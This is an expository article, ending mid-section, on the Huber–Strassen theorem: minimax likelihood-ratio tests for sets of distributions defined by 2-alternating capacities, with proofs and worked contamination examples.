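# The Huber–Strassen theorem: minimax tests and the Neyman–Pearson lemma for capacities

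## Testing between two sets of probability distributions

The Huber–Strassen theorem is a result in mathematical statistics about choosing between two hypotheses when each corresponds to a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a condition under which the test with the best worst-case errors is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between one distribution from each set. Most of the theorem's ideas are easier to see first in the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which justifies the ordinary test.

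### Simple hypotheses and the likelihood ratio

A hypothesis is simple when it specifies the probability of every possible observation, and composite when it leaves something open, such as the mean of a normal distribution. Neyman and Pearson (1933) drew this distinction in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* and solved the simple case. Let P0 be the distribution under the null hypothesis and P1 the distribution under the alternative. A test rejects the null hypothesis when the data fall in a set A, called the rejection region, and keeps it otherwise. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, which has probability P0(A). A type II error is keeping it when the alternative is true, which has probability P1(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is everything outside A.

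Shrinking A lowers the type I error and raises the type II error. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two to the investigator, because mathematics cannot settle it. They compared the problem to that of a court, which must weigh convicting an innocent man against acquitting a guilty one. Once the investigator has chosen a tolerable type I error, there is a best region, and it depends only on the likelihood ratio p1(x)/p0(x), where p0 and p1 are the probabilities (or densities, for continuous data) of the observation x under the null hypothesis and the alternative. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for any threshold t, the region A = {x : p1(x)/p0(x) ≥ t} has the smallest type II error of all regions with the same type I error.

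The proof is short. Let B be any rival region with P0(B) = P0(A), and set aside the part that A and B have in common. What is left of each has the same probability under P0. Every point in A but not in B has p1 ≥ t·p0, and every point in B but not in A has p1 < t·p0. Therefore

P1(A∖B) ≥ t·P0(A∖B) = t·P0(B∖A) ≥ P1(B∖A),

and adding back the common part gives P1(A) ≥ P1(B). (With discrete data, sometimes no region hits the chosen type I error exactly. The statistician then randomizes on the boundary.)

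The same region also minimizes t·P0(A) + P1(Aᶜ), a weighted sum of the two error probabilities, without a constraint. This weighted sum equals 1 plus the sum of t·p0(x) − p1(x) over the points in A, so the best A contains the points where t·p0(x) − p1(x) is negative and excludes those where it is positive.

The likelihood-ratio test can be only modestly better than another plausible test. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, there are five observations from a normal distribution with a known mean, the standard deviation under the alternative is twice that under the null hypothesis, and the type I error is 1%. A test based on the ordinary sample variance has a type II error of 0.49, while the likelihood-ratio test, which uses the spread around the known mean, has a type II error of 0.42.

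### One extreme observation

The likelihood ratio for n independent observations is a product with one factor per observation. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, objected that a single factor that is very large or close to zero can dominate the product.

Suppose P0 is normal with mean 0 and P1 is normal with mean 1, both with variance 1. An observation x then has likelihood ratio exp(x − 1/2). Nine observations of exactly 0 have a combined likelihood ratio of exp(−4.5), about 0.011, which favors the null hypothesis by roughly ninety to one. A tenth observation of 10 multiplies this by exp(9.5), about 13,000, so the combined ratio becomes about 148 in favor of the alternative, even though 10 is nine standard deviations from the alternative's mean. A misplaced decimal point would explain the tenth observation far better than either hypothesis does, but the model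 doesn't allow for recording errors.

The problem is just as bad when data arrive one at a time and the statistician tracks a running product, because a single factor of zero keeps the product at zero from then on. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) studies this setting.

Huber wanted a procedure in which a small minority of observations could never override the rest, though he granted that the unusual observations might be the best guide to improving the model. In the 1965 paper, he therefore clipped each factor of the likelihood ratio between two fixed numbers. To show that this sensible-looking repair is optimal, he had to state what it protects against, so he assumed that the true distribution lies in a neighborhood of P0 or of P1.

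### Worst-case errors

Let 𝒫0 be a set of distributions around P0, and 𝒫1 a set around P1. The null hypothesis is now that the true distribution belongs to 𝒫0, and the alternative is that it belongs to 𝒫1. A rejection region no longer has one type I error probability but a range of them, and likewise for type II. The worst cases are

v0(A) = sup {P(A) : P in 𝒫0} and v1(Aᶜ) = sup {P(Aᶜ) : P in 𝒫1},

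where sup is the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever there is one.

A minimax test makes the worst-case error as small as possible. Since there are two errors, there are two common ways to make this precise. Augustin (1999), in *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs*, follows Neyman and Pearson in minimizing v1(Aᶜ) while keeping v0(A) at or below a chosen level. Bednarski (1981), in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, minimizes the weighted sum t·v0(A) + v1(Aᶜ) for every t. When each set has only one member, both versions reduce to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 problem.

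The worst distribution in 𝒫0 can change with the region A, so there may be no single likelihood ratio to use. Augustin suggests looking for the hardliners of each party, since whoever convinces them has convinced everyone. The hardliners are a least favorable pair (Q0, Q1), with one distribution from each set. In every likelihood-ratio test between Q0 and Q1, each of them maximizes the error probability over its own set. The Huber–Strassen theorem gives conditions under which such a pair exists.

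If some distribution P belongs to both sets, then v0(A) + v1(Aᶜ) ≥ P(A) + P(Aᶜ) = 1 for every region A, so no test does better than ignoring the data. For example, the sets may be neighborhoods containing all distributions within ε of P0 or P1 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Saha and Ramdas require ε to be less than half the total variation distance between P0 and P1, the value at which the two neighborhoods meet.

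A long-standing complaint about the minimax criterion is that it is too pessimistic. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, accept that this is sometimes fair. A minimax test tolerates uncertainty without reducing it, so a method that estimates the unknown parameters may do better when the data reveal them. They reply that adaptive methods often have performance guarantees only for large samples, while a minimax guarantee holds for every distribution in the set. This reply seems right, and the case for the criterion is strongest when the sample is small and the errors follow no learnable pattern.

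### Upper probabilities and capacities

The functions v0 and v1 are upper probabilities. The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the lower probability is the smallest. The lower probability of A is 1 − v(Aᶜ), so either function determines the other.

Sets of probability distributions also arise without neighborhoods. Strassen (1964), in *Meßfehler und Information* ("Measurement Error and Information"), starts with a voltmeter reading. Parallax, the temperature, a knock on the table and the experimenter's wishes all affect the reading, and none of these effects repeats regularly. Often we know only that a true value *a* leads to some reading in a set *T(a)*. The lower probability of an event *E* is then the probability that *T(a)* lies inside *E*, and the upper probability is the probability that *T(a)* overlaps *E*.

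A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions that represents this kind of uncertainty. An upper probability v determines the set of all distributions Q with Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every event A. Augustin points out that this set may be larger than the one that produced v. Both sets have the same upper probability, so a rejection region has the same worst-case error over each.

Upper probabilities do not add up the way probabilities do. The theory that fits them comes from the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, who studied set functions called capacities in potential theory. A capacity v, in the version Huber and Strassen use, gives 0 to the empty set and 1 to the whole space, and never decreases when an event grows. It also satisfies two continuity conditions: v(Aₙ) rises to v(A) when the events Aₙ grow to A, and v(Fₙ) falls to v(F) when closed sets Fₙ shrink to F. It is 2-alternating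 if, in addition,

v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B.

For an ordinary probability the two sides are equal. Rearranging the inequality gives v(A∪B) − v(B) ≤ v(A) − v(A∩B). The left side is the increase in v when the outcomes in A but not in B are added to B, and the right side is the increase when they are added to the smaller event A∩B. The inequality is therefore a law of diminishing returns, because adding the same outcomes to a larger event increases v by no more than adding them to a smaller one.

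The inequality can also be read in a way closer to testing. The event A∩B is contained in A∪B. Suppose one distribution Q in the set is the worst case for both, meaning that it gives each event its upper probability. Then the left side of the inequality is Q(A∩B) + Q(A∪B) = Q(A) + Q(B), which cannot exceed v(A) + v(B), so the inequality holds. Bednarski uses a lemma of Huber and Strassen to derive a converse for a wide class of capacities, showing that one distribution attains every upper probability along a finite chain of nested closed events of positive probability. This matters because the rejection regions of a likelihood-ratio test are also nested, shrinking as the threshold t increases.

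Not every upper probability v satisfies the 2-alternating inequality v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B). For example, suppose two coins are each known to be fair, but nothing is known about how they depend on each other. If A is heads on the first coin and B is heads on the second, then v(A) = v(B) = 1/2. The probability of two heads is largest when the coins always agree, which gives v(A ∩ B) = 1/2, and the probability of at least one head is largest when they always disagree, which gives v(A ∪ B) = 1. The left side is then 3/2 and the right side is 1. The inequality fails because no single joint distribution maximizes both probabilities.

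### Concave functions of a probability

An easy way to construct a set function v that satisfies the inequality is to start with a distribution P and a concave function f from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with f(1) = 1, then define v(∅) = 0 and v(A) = f(P(A)) for every nonempty event A. Concave means that the graph of f never dips below the straight line between two of its points.

Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, gives the proof in a few lines. Let a = P(A∩B), b = P(A∪B), x = P(A) and y = P(B). Then a + b = x + y, and both x and y lie between a and b. So for some λ between 0 and 1,

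x = λa + (1−λ)b and y = (1−λ)a + λb.

Concavity gives f(x) ≥ λf(a) + (1−λ)f(b) and f(y) ≥ (1−λ)f(a) + λf(b). Adding these gives f(x) + f(y) ≥ f(a) + f(b), which is the 2-alternating inequality. If A and B are disjoint, v(∅) = 0 replaces f(0), and the inequality still holds because this cannot increase the right-hand side.

Concavity is also necessary for the recipe to work for every P. Bednarski shows this with the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. For y < x and midpoint m = (x+y)/2, let A = [0, m] and B = [0, y] ∪ [m, x]. Both events have probability m, their union has probability x and their intersection has probability y. The inequality becomes f(x) + f(y) ≤ 2f(m), so f(m) is at least the average of f(x) and f(y).

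The neighborhoods that Huber used in 1965 are special cases. A contamination neighborhood consists of all mixtures (1−ε)P + εH, where H may be any distribution at all. The worst H for an event A puts all its mass inside A, so v(A) = (1−ε)P(A) + ε. In a total variation neighborhood of radius δ, the worst distribution moves mass δ from outside A to inside it, or all the mass there is if less than δ lies outside, and v(A) = min(P(A) + δ, 1). Both come from

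f(x) = min((1−ε)x + ε + δ, 1),

with δ = 0 for contamination and ε = 0 for total variation. The graph is a straight line with a cap at 1, so it is concave.

A rejection region with probability 0.05 under P0 has a worst-case type I error of 0.145 under 10% contamination and 0.15 in a total variation neighborhood of radius 0.1. These upper probabilities are close, but Saha and Ramdas note that the total variation neighborhood is strictly larger. Under 10% contamination, every event keeps at least 90% of its original probability, while a distribution within 0.1 of P0 in total variation can assign probability zero to an event that had probability 0.05.

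Bednarski adds the capacity v(A) = min(c·P(A), 1) with c > 1. Its credal set contains the distributions whose density relative to P is at most c. These distributions put no mass where P has none, so the set is better suited to a model that is roughly right everywhere than to one exposed to gross errors.

### How the 1973 paper came about

Strassen's 1964 paper contained a Neyman–Pearson lemma for capacities of the voltmeter kind on finite spaces. These capacities come from random sets and form a narrower class than the 2-alternating ones. Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, proved a result about 2-alternating capacities, and Bednarski attributes the lemma for 2-alternating capacities on finite spaces to the two papers together.

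Huber came to the problem from robust statistics. An earlier theory of his held only in the limit of large samples, which was unsatisfactory because 1% contamination means something quite different in a sample of 10 than in a sample of 1,000. His 1965 paper gave exact results for finite samples. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008), Huber recalled that Strassen read this paper, connected it with his own thesis and remarked that it was essentially a capacity argument. Huber knew Choquet's work but called the idea of using it here "really Strassen's".

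Huber and Strassen could not get beyond finite sets and set the work aside. In 1970, Strassen proposed a final effort. Huber did most of the work at Princeton, and by the time a draft was ready, Strassen had moved on to computational complexity. They left the draft until both had forgotten the details. The published paper contained some errors, to Huber's lasting regret, and a correction appeared in 1974.

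Huber and Strassen asserted in their abstract that "all the neighborhoods customarily used" to express approximate knowledge have the 2-alternating structure. For contamination and total variation, the concave-function argument proves the required inequality, but the continuity condition can fail. On the real line, the closed sets [n, ∞) shrink to the empty set as n grows, yet any one of them can contain all the contamination, so their upper probabilities never fall below ε, while v(∅) = 0. Strictly speaking, the 1973 theorem therefore covered these two neighborhoods only on compact spaces, such as a closed interval.

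Buja removed the restriction by changing the topology. Every complete separable metric space, including the real line, can be given a compact topology with the same measurable events. In a compact space, closed sets that shrink to nothing must be empty from some point on, so the sequences that caused the problem no longer arise. The distributions, events and error probabilities do not change, and the theorem now applies to contaminated data on the real line.

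## The theorem worked through on contaminated data

Let v0 and v1 be 2-alternating capacities, and let 𝒫0 and 𝒫1 contain every distribution that stays at or below v0 and v1 respectively on every event. Huber and Strassen proved that there are then distributions Q0 in 𝒫0 and Q1 in 𝒫1, with likelihood ratio π = Q1/Q0, such that for every threshold t

Q0(π > t) = v0(π > t) and Q1(π ≤ t) = v1(π ≤ t).

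This makes (Q0, Q1) a least favorable pair, since the events π > t are the rejection regions of the likelihood-ratio tests between them.

It follows quickly that these tests are minimax. Let A be the region π > t, and let B be any rival whose worst-case type I error is no larger, so that v0(B) ≤ v0(A). Then Q0(B) ≤ v0(B) ≤ v0(A) = Q0(A), and the ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma gives Q1(Bᶜ) ≥ Q1(Aᶜ). Hence

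v1(Bᶜ) ≥ Q1(Bᶜ) ≥ Q1(Aᶜ) = v1(Aᶜ),

and the rival's worst-case type II error is at least as large as A's. Economists use the theorem this way when a theory leaves open which of several distributions generates the data, as in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019).

### The proof on a finite space

The hard part is showing that the least favorable pair exists. *The Description of Least Favorable Pairs in Huber-Strassen Theory, Finite Case* (Bronevich, 2011) gives a complete proof for finite sample spaces. The proof first finds the best rejection regions, then derives a ratio from them, and finally constructs two distributions with that ratio.

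In this example, an observation is low, middle or high, with probabilities P0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under the null hypothesis and P1 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) under the alternative. Up to 10% of the data may be contaminated, so v0(A) = 0.9·P0(A) + 0.1 for every nonempty event A, and v1 is defined the same way from P1.

**Step 1: find the best regions.** For each t > 0, let w_t(A) = t·v0(A) + v1(Aᶜ), the weighted sum of the two worst-case errors, and look for the region that minimizes it. There are eight possible regions here, and four of them are never best. The other four are:

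| Rejection region A | v0(A) | v1(Aᶜ) | w_t(A) | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all outcomes | 1 | 0 | t | t ≤ 0.352 |
| middle, high | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.46t + 0.19 | 0.352 ≤ t ≤ 1 |
| high | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.19t + 0.46 | 1 ≤ t ≤ 2.842 |
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | t ≥ 2.842 |

At t = 1, the smallest sum of worst-case errors is 0.65. Without contamination it would be 0.50.

**Step 2: show that the regions are nested.** In the table, the best region shrinks as t grows and never gains an outcome that it has lost. The 2-alternating inequality guarantees this in general. Taking complements turns unions into intersections, so both terms of w_t satisfy the inequality, and

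w_t(A∪B) + w_t(A∩B) ≤ w_t(A) + w_t(B).

A function with this property is submodular. Now suppose A minimizes w_s and B minimizes w_t, with s ≤ t. Start from the inequality for w_s and add (t−s)·v0(A∩B) to the left side and (t−s)·v0(B), which is at least as large, to the right. The result is

w_s(A∪B) + w_t(A∩B) ≤ w_s(A) + w_t(B).

Since A and B are minimizers, neither term on the left can be smaller than its counterpart on the right. Each term therefore equals its counterpart, so A∩B also minimizes w_t.

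When s = t, this means that the intersection of two best regions is also a best region, so there is a smallest one, A_t. When s < t, it means that A_s∩A_t is a best region for t. Since A_t is the smallest best region for t, A_s∩A_t must contain it, so A_t lies inside A_s.

**Step 3: define the ratio.** Let π(x) be the value of t at which the outcome x drops out of A_t. The regions A_t are then the sets where π > t. They have the form of a likelihood-ratio test, although we have not yet constructed the distributions Q0 and Q1. In the example, the low outcome drops out at 0.19/0.54 = 0.352, the middle one at 1 and the high one at 0.54/0.19 = 2.842.

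**Step 4: construct the pair.** Q0 must give every region in the chain its upper probability under v0, and Q1 must do the same for the complements under v1. In the example this leaves no choice. Q0 gives 0.19 to the high outcome and 0.46 to middle and high together, while Q1 gives 0.19 to low and 0.46 to low and middle together. Therefore

Q0 = (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) and Q1 = (0.19, 0.27, 0.54).

Q0 is P0 with all the contamination on the high outcome, where it looks most like evidence for the alternative. Q1 is P1 with all the contamination on the low outcome.

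For the general case, write the chain as C₀ ⊃ C₁ ⊃ … ⊃ Cₘ, from the whole space down to the empty set. Let t be the value at which the best region shrinks from Cₖ₋₁ to Cₖ. Both regions minimize w_t at that point, so

t·[v0(Cₖ₋₁) − v0(Cₖ)] = v1(Cₖᶜ) − v1(Cₖ₋₁ᶜ).

The bracket on the left is the probability that Q0 must assign to the outcomes dropped at this step, and the right side is the probability that Q1 must assign to them. Their ratio is t, as required.

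If several outcomes drop out together, Q0 and Q1 have to divide their probability among them in the same proportions. For any group E of these outcomes, v0 sets a ceiling on Q0(E), namely v0(Cₖ∪E) − v0(Cₖ), and v1 sets a floor under Q1(E), namely v1(Cₖᶜ) − v1((Cₖ∪E)ᶜ). The floor is never higher than t times the ceiling, because otherwise Cₖ∪E would have a smaller w_t than Cₖ. The ceiling is submodular and the floor satisfies the reverse inequality, and a known lemma then supplies an additive function between them, which gives the division. (Outcomes with ratio zero or infinity need a separate but easier argument.)

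It remains to check that Q0 belongs to 𝒫0, meaning that Q0(E) ≤ v0(E) for every event E and not only for those in the chain. Under Q0, the part of E that drops out at step k has probability at most the amount by which adding it to Cₖ raises v0. By the law of diminishing returns, adding it to the smaller event E∩Cₖ raises v0 by at least as much, so its probability is at most v0(E∩Cₖ₋₁) − v0(E∩Cₖ). Summing over all the steps gives Q0(E) ≤ v0(E). The same argument with complements works for Q1.

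This proof uses the 2-alternating inequality to show that the regions are nested and that a single distribution attains the worst case on all of them. The pair need not be unique, but Bronevich notes that the ratio is unique except on outcomes to which both distributions give probability zero.

### The clipped likelihood ratio

In the example, the original likelihood ratios P1/P0 are 1/6, 1 and 6, and the ratios Q1/Q0 are 0.352, 1 and 2.842. The extreme values have moved inward and the middle one has not changed. Huber's 1965 formulas show that this always happens under contamination. Write r(x) = p1(x)/p0(x) for the original ratio. There are two clips, a < 1 < b, and the pair is

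- Q0 with density (1−ε)·p0 where r ≤ b, and (1−ε)·p1/b where r > b;
- Q1 with density (1−ε)·p1 where r ≥ a, and (1−ε)·a·p0 where r < a.

Dividing one by the other gives r between the clips, b above them and a below them. The clips follow from the requirement that each density has total probability 1:

P1(r > b)/b − P0(r > b) = ε/(1−ε) and a·P0(r < a) − P1(r < a) = ε/(1−ε).

In the example, the first equation is 0.6/b − 0.1 = 1/9, which again gives b = 2.842. As ε grows, the clips move toward each other. At ε = 1/3 both clips reach 1 and Q0 and Q1 both equal (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so no test does better than one that ignores the data.

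The three-outcome example is too symmetric to show why clipping matters in practice. Its two extreme log ratios shrink by the same factor, so the clipped and unclipped statistics rank every possible sample in the same order. Clipping does matter for the earlier sample of nine observations of 0 and one of 10, with normal distributions centered on 0 and 1. With 10% contamination, the clips are about 0.54 and 1.87. The last observation then contributes a factor of 1.87 instead of 13,000, and the sample favors the null hypothesis by about 48 to 1. However, clipping also weakens the evidence from a genuine observation of 3, whose factor in favor of the alternative falls from about 12 to 1.87.

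### Any number of observations

We have shown that the pair is least favorable for a single observation. For n independent observations, the test multiplies the clipped ratios, or equivalently adds their logarithms. For every P in 𝒫0 and every threshold, π is no more likely to exceed the threshold under P than under Q0. We can therefore simulate an observation from P and one from Q0 so that the first never has the larger ratio, by feeding the same random number between 0 and 1 into the inverse distribution function of π under each. Doing this n times and adding the logarithms gives two sums, and the sum under P never exceeds the sum under Q0. The type I error is therefore largest when every observation comes from Q0. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the type II error is largest when every observation comes from Q1.

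The argument needs a single pair that is worst at every threshold. We could conclude nothing about a sum from a pair that is worst at only one threshold, because many combinations of individual ratios can make the sum exceed its threshold.

The observations need not share a distribution, so the contamination may change from one to the next. Fauß and colleagues add that the observations need not be independent, as long as the distribution of each one, given the earlier ones, stays inside the set. Such dependence cannot raise the error probabilities above their values for independent draws from Q0 or Q1. Accommodating strong dependence, however, may require sets so large that the test becomes useless.

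In the three-outcome example, a second observation lowers the smallest sum of worst-case errors from 0.65 to 0.56. With clean data, it would fall from 0.50 to 0.35.

### The closest pair

The least favorable pair is also the pair of distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by the formula

D_f(P1, P0) = Σ f(p1(x)/p0(x))·p0(x),

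where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give the total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, among others. These measures often disagree about which of two pairs is closer. Yet (Q0, Q1) minimizes all of them at once over the two sets.

Q0 and Q1 minimize every f-divergence between 𝒫0 and 𝒫1 because they maximize the weighted error sums used in the proof. For two single distributions R0 and R1 with densities r0 and r1, the smallest value of t·R0(A) + R1(Aᶜ) over all regions A is the sum of min(t·r0(x), r1(x)) over all outcomes x. If R0 and R1 belong to 𝒫0 and 𝒫1, this sum cannot exceed the smallest value of w_t, and Q0 and Q1 attain that value for every t. Any smooth convex f is a linear function minus a mixture of the functions min(t, y), with nonnegative weights f″(t). The linear part contributes the same amount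 for every pair of distributions. Each f-divergence is therefore a constant minus a mixture of these error sums, so it is smallest when they are all largest.

Conversely, a pair that minimizes every smooth f-divergence is least favorable. *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities* (Bednarski, 1982) starts from a related idea, showing that the two sets contain a least informative pair, and derives the Neyman–Pearson lemma for capacities from that.

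This property helps with finding the pair. The 1973 theorem guarantees that one exists but gives no general method for finding it, and Augustin recounts that Huber had found the 1965 pair by heuristic reasoning. Later authors worked out formulas for particular neighborhoods, and Augustin showed that linear programming finds the pair on any finite space where there is one. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, uses divergences. If a least favorable pair exists, it maximizes the sum of q1(x)^u·q0(x)^(1−u) for every u between 0 and 1, so if the solution for any one u is unique, it must be that pair. Gül used this to derive the pair for total variation neighborhoods of unequal size. Sets with no least favorable pair can still have a closest pair under any one divergence, but the test between those two distributions may not be minimax.

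### How many observations it takes

If a least favorable pair exists, the number of observations needed to bring the sum of worst-case errors down to 0.1 is of order 1/H², where H² = Σ(√q1(x) − √q0(x))² is the squared Hellinger distance. In the three-outcome example, H² is 0.420 for clean data and 0.179 for the least favorable pair, which suggests that 10% contamination multiplies the required sample by about 2.3. The exact error probabilities agree fairly well with this estimate, since six observations are enough with clean data and fifteen with contaminated data.

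Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, asked how this number depends on ε. They also considered subtractive contamination, in which an adversary deletes data instead of adding it. The probability of any outcome can then rise by a factor of at most 1+ε. This is Bednarski's capacity min(c·P(A), 1) with c = 1+ε, so the Huber–Strassen theorem guarantees a pair, and the 2026 paper gives formulas for it. The likelihood ratio is again clipped, with clips that solve

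P1(r > b) − b·P0(r > b) = ε/(1+ε) and P0(r < a) − P1(r < a)/a = ε/(1+ε).

For the three outcomes and ε = 0.1, the least favorable pair is Q0 = (0.56, 0.33, 0.11) and Q1 = (0.11, 0.33, 0.56). The clips are 0.196 and 5.09, and the sum of worst-case errors is 0.55, compared with 0.65 for added data. A clip does not exist when P1 gives more than ε/(1+ε) probability to outcomes that are impossible under P0, because the adversary cannot delete all of them and a single surviving one proves the alternative.

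The required sample size can change abruptly with ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, where P0 = (1/2 − 10η, 1/2 + 8η, 2η), P1 = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and η is small. The third outcome is rare, but observing it proves the null hypothesis. In total variation neighborhoods of radius η, the worst distribution in 𝒫0 moves probability η away from this outcome and the worst one in 𝒫1 moves η onto it. Both then give it probability η, so it carries no information. Only the small difference in the first two outcomes remains, and H² is about 64η². If the radius is only 0.9η, the third outcome has probability 1.1η under one hypothesis and 0.9η under the other, which adds about 0.01η to H². When η is one in a million, this 10% reduction in the radius cuts the required sample by a factor of about 160.

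Jumps of this kind occur in all three contamination models, but they have limits. As long as ε is at most a quarter of the total variation distance between P0 and P1, the required sample size is at most of order the square of the size needed for clean data. Changes in ε of order ε² or less alter the required size only by a constant factor. The jump in the example is also large only because contamination is very rare. When η is one in ten thousand, the same 10% reduction cuts the required sample size by a factor of only 2.6.

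Underestimating ε is more dangerous. Suppose the true radius is η, again one in a million, but the statistician designs the test for 0.9η. The test counts each occurrence of the third outcome as evidence for the null hypothesis, by a factor of 1.1/0.9, although that outcome is equally likely under both worst-case distributions. If the data come from the worst-case distribution in 𝒫1, these occurrences outweigh the faint evidence from the other two outcomes, and the average log ratio favors the null hypothesis. With a threshold of 1, the type II error therefore tends to 1 as the sample grows. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that such failures are possible in all three models even when the relative error in ε is arbitrarily small.

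Overestimating ε preserves the worst-case guarantee, because the larger neighborhoods contain the smaller ones, but it may require a much larger sample than necessary. The choice between adding, deleting and moving probability matters less. Up to constant factors, testing with total variation neighborhoods of radius ε never requires more data than testing with contamination at 2ε, and the comparison with deletion is nearly the same. Letting an adversary see the whole sample before corrupting it is equivalent, again up to constants, to increasing ε slightly.

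## Which sets have a least favorable pair

The proof on a finite space needed only the 2-alternating inequality and sets that contain every distribution bounded by their upper probabilities. On infinite spaces, the theorem also needs a continuity condition. Buja satisfied this condition for contaminated data on the real line by giving the line a compact topology.

Buja defines the topology using a theorem of Kuratowski, which pairs the points of the real line one-to-one with those of [0, 1] so that measurable sets correspond to measurable sets in both directions. Buja calls a set of real numbers closed when the corresponding subset of [0, 1] is closed.

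Buja's conditions on v do not involve a topology, so he suspected that a proof without one should exist. A referee doubted this because many facts about probability measures depend on topological assumptions.

### The converse

Huber and Strassen called their condition "in a certain sense also necessary". If a set 𝒫0 of distributions on a finite space has a least favorable pair against each distribution outside it, then v0 is 2-alternating and 𝒫0 contains every distribution Q with Q(A) ≤ v0(A) for all events A. Bednarski proved a modified version for infinite spaces in 1982. Lembcke proved the full result for complete separable metric spaces in *The Necessity of Strongly Subadditive Capacities for Neyman-Pearson Minimax Tests* (1988), assuming that 𝒫0 is compact under weak convergence.

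Q0 must attain the upper probability of every rejection region in a nested chain, and the chain depends on the alternative. A least favorable pair exists against every alternative if and only if, for any two nested events, some member of 𝒫0 attains both upper probabilities. This condition makes v0 2-alternating.

The converse assumes that a least favorable pair exists against every possible alternative, which nobody needs in practice, so it does not rule out a pair in a particular problem. Augustin pointed this out after statisticians had long taken the converse to mean that nothing could be done without 2-alternating capacities.

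### Parameter intervals

Augustin's main example is a family of distributions with monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that the density at a higher parameter divided by the density at a lower one never decreases in x. The normal distributions with variance 1 are such a family, with the mean as the parameter. Suppose the null hypothesis contains those with means from −3 to 0, and the alternative those with means from 1 to 4. The least favorable pair consists of the two nearest members, with means 0 and 1. Their likelihood ratio exp(x − 1/2) increases with x, so tests based on it reject the null hypothesis when x > c for some threshold c. The probability of rejection increases with the mean, so the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is largest at mean 0, and the probability of wrongly accepting it is largest at mean 1.

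The upper probability v0 is nevertheless not 2-alternating. Let A contain the numbers from −3 to −2 and those above 1, and let B contain the numbers from −2 to −1 and those above 1. Then v0(A) is about 0.38 and v0(B) about 0.39. The union has upper probability 0.68, attained near mean −2, and the intersection has upper probability 0.16, attained at mean 0. These last two values sum to 0.84, but 2-alternation requires their sum to be at most v0(A) + v0(B), which is 0.77. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026) list normal means among the cases that the 1973 theorem covers in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, but the pair exists here because the likelihood ratio is monotone.

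Parameter intervals can also be combined with contamination. Suppose the mean lies in its interval and 10% of the data may come from anywhere. Augustin proved that one can first reduce each interval to its least favorable member, then find the least favorable pair for the contamination neighborhoods around those members. For the intervals above, this again gives the likelihood ratio exp(x − 1/2) clipped at about 0.54 and 1.87. The two-step method also works for many other neighborhoods, under extra conditions that normal distributions satisfy.

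### Two coins with unknown dependence

Two fair coins with unknown dependence also violate the inequality, because the side that should be smaller is 3/2 and the other is 1. With the outcomes in the order HH, HT, TH, TT, the null hypothesis contains the distributions (a, ½−a, ½−a, a) with a between 0 and ½.

This set has a least favorable pair against some alternatives. Suppose the alternative is that the first coin lands heads 70% of the time and the second is fair and independent of the first, which gives the distribution (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15). Then Q0 = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) is least favorable, because the only nontrivial rejection region to check is heads on the first coin, and every distribution in the null hypothesis gives it probability ½.

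Against P1 = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) there is no pair. A least favorable Q0 would have to maximize the sum of min(t·q0(x), p1(x)) over the four outcomes for every weight t, a criterion that Fauß and colleagues recommend as the easiest to check. Here the sum is

min(ta, 0.4) + min(t(½−a), 0.3) + min(t(½−a), 0.2) + min(ta, 0.1).

At t = 0.7 it is largest when a is between 0.143 and 0.214, and at t = 1.3 when a is between 0.269 and 0.308. No value of a maximizes it at both weights.

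The finite-space proof fails here at its last step, which uses the law of diminishing returns to show that Q0(E) is at most v0(E). The best rejection region is the whole space for t up to 0.6, the event that the first coin lands heads for t between 0.6 and 1.4, and the empty set for larger t. These regions are nested, so they still define a ratio, which is 1.4 on HH and HT and 0.6 on TH and TT. Dividing P1 by this ratio gives Q0 = (0.286, 0.214, 0.333, 0.167). Under Q0 the first coin is fair, but the second lands heads with probability 0.619, so Q0 is not in the null hypothesis.

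A minimax test still exists for one toss of the two coins. With equal weights, rejecting when the first coin shows heads has worst-case errors of 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. This test is minimax because no test has a smaller sum even against the single distribution with a = ¼.

Without a least favorable pair, however, the test does not extend to repeated tosses. Suppose both coins are tossed twice. The best test that uses only the first coin rejects when it lands heads both times, with an error sum of 0.76. If the dependence is the same on both tosses, a better test also rejects when the first coin shows one head and the second shows two. Its error sum is 0.725, the smallest possible. If the dependence may change between tosses, the smallest possible sum is 0.75. With a least favorable pair, the two smallest sums would be equal, since independent draws from Q0 would be the worst case in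 both cases.

### Sets that are too small

A set whose upper probability is 2-alternating can also lack a least favorable pair if the set leaves out distributions that the upper probability allows.

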